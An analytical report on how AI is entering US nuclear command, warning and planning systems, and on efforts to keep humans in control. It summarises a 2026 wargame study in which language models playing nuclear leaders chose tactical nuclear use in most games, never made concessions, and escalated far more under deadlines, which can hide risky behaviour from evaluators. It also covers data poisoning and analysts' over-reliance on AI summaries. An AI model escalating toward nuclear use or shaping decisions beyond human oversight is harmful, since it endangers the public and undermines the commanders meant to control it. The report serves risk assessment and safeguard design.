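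AI can still affect those decisions from outside the nuclear system. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) pointed out that conventional intelligence and decision-support systems shape the information nuclear commanders receive. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, therefore distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, which includes the hardware and software that make it possible. A government can keep AI out of nuclear command and control while still using it throughout NC3.

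### Six functions

For each function in the United States, the table lists the best public evidence, the human work that AI would shorten, and the checking that AI would add.

| Function | Public status in late 2026 | Human step it would shorten | Check it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Pentagon project announced | Comparing satellite, radar and intelligence reports | Finding out whether the sensors really agree independently |
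| Warning assessment | False-track filter under development in 2024; other uses proposed | Ruling out false alarms | Reviewing what the filter discarded |
| Cyber defence | Work under way | Searching networks for intruders | Confirming an intrusion before cutting a link |
| Planning | Official encouragement | Calculating timing, routes and damage | Checking the data and assumptions |
| Option generation | Proposed by outside analysts | Drafting alternatives to prepared plans | Looking for options the program left out |
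| Message handling | No known AI project | Formatting and routing orders | Comparing the message with the original order |

The sensor-fusion project belongs to the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the office plans software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Combining the data could weaken the rule that two different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. In an example with invented numbers, the satellites wrongly report a launch on one day in 100, and the radars independently do the same. Both are wrong on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But if the software uses the satellite report to help interpret faint radar returns, and half the time finds a missile that is not there, the radars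 will seem to confirm a false satellite report on one day in 200. An officer would have to check whether the radar would have reported a missile without the satellite data.

In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing warning-assessment software for the Space Force that uses machine learning to reject false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. According to Agahi, software could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and look for odd sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument.

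A filter that checked whether objects moved like missiles would probably have rejected the radar echoes from the moon that caused a false alarm in 1960, and it might have rejected the sunlight that apparently set off the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983. It would not have helped with NORAD's false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, because the false data entered the system after the sensors.

A filter can also discard a real missile. If its errors were random, it would hardly ever reject every missile in a large attack. But if an enemy used a type of missile that was new to the software, the filter might reject all of them for the same reason. Someone would therefore have to check the rejected tracks, which would use up some of the time the filter saved.

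Nuclear command systems need cyber defence partly because modernisation introduces digital equipment, which has weaknesses that analogue equipment lacked. Software can search records of network activity much faster than people can. Deciding how to respond to an alert is harder, because disconnecting a suspicious link might stop an intruder or might cut off a missile base during a crisis.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes planning and predictive maintenance (finding parts that are about to fail) as promising uses of AI. As with 465L, faster planning would do little to shorten the response to an attack. Maintenance software might be more valuable than a faster display if it found a part like NORAD's faulty chip before the part sent out false warnings.

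Using AI to generate options would bring it closest to the President. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes how a program could design alternatives to the prepared war plans and estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of each. Somebody would have to check those estimates in the same few minutes the President has to decide.

AI would help message handling least, because ordinary software can do the reformatting that delayed orders in 1967. A language model could change an order's meaning when rewriting it, so a person would have to compare the two versions before anyone acted on the order.

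The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts and commanders' statements that a seventh use is predicting enemy launches so that the United States can prevent them. The military calls this "left of launch". Such a forecast would arrive earlier than any satellite warning, but officers could not confirm it by looking for a rocket plume. An adversary who feared a pre-emptive strike based on a forecast would also have a reason to launch sooner.

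### What other nuclear states are doing

The evidence from other countries is thinner and consists mostly of statements. The Arms Control Association's September 2026 editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. "Racing" is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's account of the American nuclear system. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute was more cautious, writing in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

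AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to give up such decisions, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's leader, can order a launch. This is a good reason to doubt that China will automate the launch order, but a weaker reason to think it will keep AI out of warning or intelligence, because a leader who decides alone still needs information.

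Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. That statement is compatible with Perimeter, which reportedly left the launch to officers in a bunker.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had done so together. Other American commitments are worded differently and cover different steps.

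| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear policy review, October 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | American policy |
| Statement by Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint political statement |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions | Policy stated in law |
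| Report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the same decisions, "in all cases" | American policy |
| Senate committee's defence bill, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a weapon | A ban, if Congress passes it |

The joint statement does not mention the information used to make the decision. A country could therefore use AI to assess a warning, choose three options and recommend one of them without violating the statement, as long as a person gave the order. The American policy is broader because it also covers informing the President.

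It is unclear, though, what a human in the loop for "informing" would do. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites the Pentagon's 2012 definition, in which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise specific targets. That definition suits a Patriot battery but not a display that combines 20 intelligence reports into a paragraph. With such a display, a person takes part whether an analyst reads all 20 reports before passing the paragraph on or only glances at the paragraph.

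*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the U.S. Congress's annual defence act, covers more than its table entry suggests. It states that AI should not compromise how weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities or the principle of positive human action in carrying out the President's decisions. It also endorses careful use of AI to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. The section has little force, with no ban, no penalty and no definition of positive human action.

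The Senate Armed Services Committee went further. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft leaves out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier. A program could therefore still choose the targets in the plan put before the President, although he would have to make the decision himself.

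According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November, and disputes over spending and Iran made its future uncertain. President Trump had already ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable. Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that he also gave the department 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command.

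Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control, but the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for it. Britain promises "human political control", and China said in its 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility. Russia accepts human control over weapons that use AI but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. This position may be convenient for Russia, but it correctly argues that international law does not define those terms.

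### More time or less

Supporters of AI in warning and decision support argue from how little time a President now has to respond. Satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can study in a crisis. Agahi suggests that software could process the data faster, flag faulty sensors and let operators concentrate on credible threats. A President who learned within two minutes that a warning was false would not have to discuss retaliation. If the warning were real, early confirmation would leave more time to decide how to respond.

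New Paradigms Forum makes a similar argument about options. It accepts that a President with AI support might decide worse than one with many experienced advisers and several days. But in a missile attack he would have neither the advisers nor the time, so AI support should be compared with a short briefing and a book of prepared plans. A program that could estimate the consequences of a smaller strike might make him less likely to choose a larger one just because a plan for it was ready.

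A few people want much more automation. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter an attack on Washington (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). The official commitments to human control rule out a fully automatic version.

Critics worry about what happens before the President is involved. Shanahan thinks the most consequential risk may be that AI speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, even if it never has authority over a weapon. He considers "epistemic capture" more insidious than automation bias. The term suggests that people can no longer form a picture of events without the machine. They would have no separate radar display to check, while an officer with automation bias has one but may fail to look at it.

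The Arms Control Association editorial also raises the concern that commanders under pressure might consider only the options an algorithm gives them. Prepared war plans already limit a President's choices, but officers spent months writing those plans and can explain them. A program might produce new options during a crisis for reasons its users could not reconstruct.

Software can also remove uncertainty from a warning before it reaches the President. Suppose an analyst thinks a launch is 60 per cent likely, and a program turns this into "a launch has probably occurred". A second program, summarising the first, might write "following the launch". The President can then no longer see the 40 per cent chance that nothing happened, even though nobody has lied or changed the data. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*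 also warned about deliberate deception, including data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the information a model learns from. It quotes experts who consider language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions.

Faster software does not make a missile fly faster, so anyone who claims that AI would leave less time to decide must also explain what uses up the time it saves. If processing takes two minutes instead of five, the President gains three minutes, but planners might use them up by adding options to the briefing or expecting an earlier decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes another way to lose the time, in which AI speeds up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. This is most plausible in a conventional war or a cyberattack, where missile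 flight time does not set the pace and each side can act as quickly as its machines allow.

The Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems makes a crisis more likely to involve nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association points out that a cyberattack aimed at conventional operations could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. The side under attack might have only minutes to decide what the attacker intended.

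Recent wars have not shown how much time people gain from AI. Agahi writes that AI greatly reduced the time the United States needed for targeting in its 2026 war with Iran, but does not say by how much or how long people spent reviewing the targets. Without the review time, it is unclear whether targeting was faster because of better software or less checking.

### Language models as wartime leaders

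*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

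On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice for that turn. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale the models could not see. Each percentage in the table is the share of a model's 14 appearances in which it reached that score or higher.

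| Threshold | Score | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 125 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 450 | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 850 | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. The true figure may be lower, because the scale places a strategic threat above the actual use of a tactical weapon. A model that jumped from conventional fighting to a strategic threat would have crossed the "tactical use" line without using a nuclear weapon. One Claude player chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The models were still aggressive, and none ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

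GPT-5.2 differed most between games with and without a deadline. In the nine games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. In the 12 games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. Its median highest score rose from 175 to 900. It reached all-out war twice, but both times the simulation had randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one, a feature Payne included to represent accidents. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

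Payne acknowledges that these results do not isolate the effect of time. Deadlines varied by crisis, and the games with deadlines included those about a feared first strike and the survival of a regime, so GPT-5.2 may have responded to the higher stakes as well as to the deadline. The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory. A player that was behind near the deadline could expect to lose if it did nothing, so a gamble made sense within the game, whereas a President whose forces can survive an attack faces no such penalty for waiting.

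Playing a leader is also different from advising one. Payne's models chose actions that no person could question or reject, whereas an adviser affects events only by changing what a person believes or does. An aggressive adviser might do no harm if the President ignored it, but even a cautious one might do great harm by reporting a false alarm as a real attack. Payne also gave the models a contest to win, while an adviser's task might be to judge whether a radar track is a missile.

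Experimenters could test a model's advice by giving experienced officers the same simulated crisis with and without it, under short and long deadlines. They would need to record what the officers decided, how long they took and which facts they checked. Payne's study had no human players for comparison. He cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That finding is a reason to test an AI adviser carefully, but it does not show how much the model's aggression would influence the person it advised.

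Newer models may also behave differently from the three in the study. The deadline result is still a useful warning for anyone who evaluates them, because GPT-5.2 would have seemed reliably restrained if tested only in games without a deadline.

### Turning the promise into rules

The principle that humans should hold launch authority is now widely accepted, and the debate has moved to what it should require in practice. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November article from the Arms Control Association, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn this principle into operational safeguards.

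Two members of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts made specific proposals in September. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on AI attacking such systems autonomously and a military hotline for AI incidents. As The Straits Times reports, he also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different amounts of automation.

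Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents involving very advanced AI, and a dialogue that was to meet by November. In its account of the meeting, China repeated that AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. The channel could still be useful. If a malfunctioning program entered a nuclear network, its owner could call before the other side had to guess who had sent it, though the call would help only if the other side believed it.

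Governments can do more inside their own systems without waiting for an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. It argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Nuclear operators and the developers of advanced models also rarely understand each other's fields.

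A review could test human control instead of just confirming that a person has to press a button. Reviewers could feed a false attack into a copy of the warning system, as NORAD accidentally did with its live system in 1979, and time how long officers took to reject it. They could then repeat the test with the AI summary switched off. If officers rejected the false attack more slowly with the summary, or accepted it more often, this would reveal a problem that rules about launch authority don't address. Major software changes could quickly make the results outdated, and repeating the tests could be expensive.

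The Senate committee's bill includes some of the tools needed for military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would test the systems in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.
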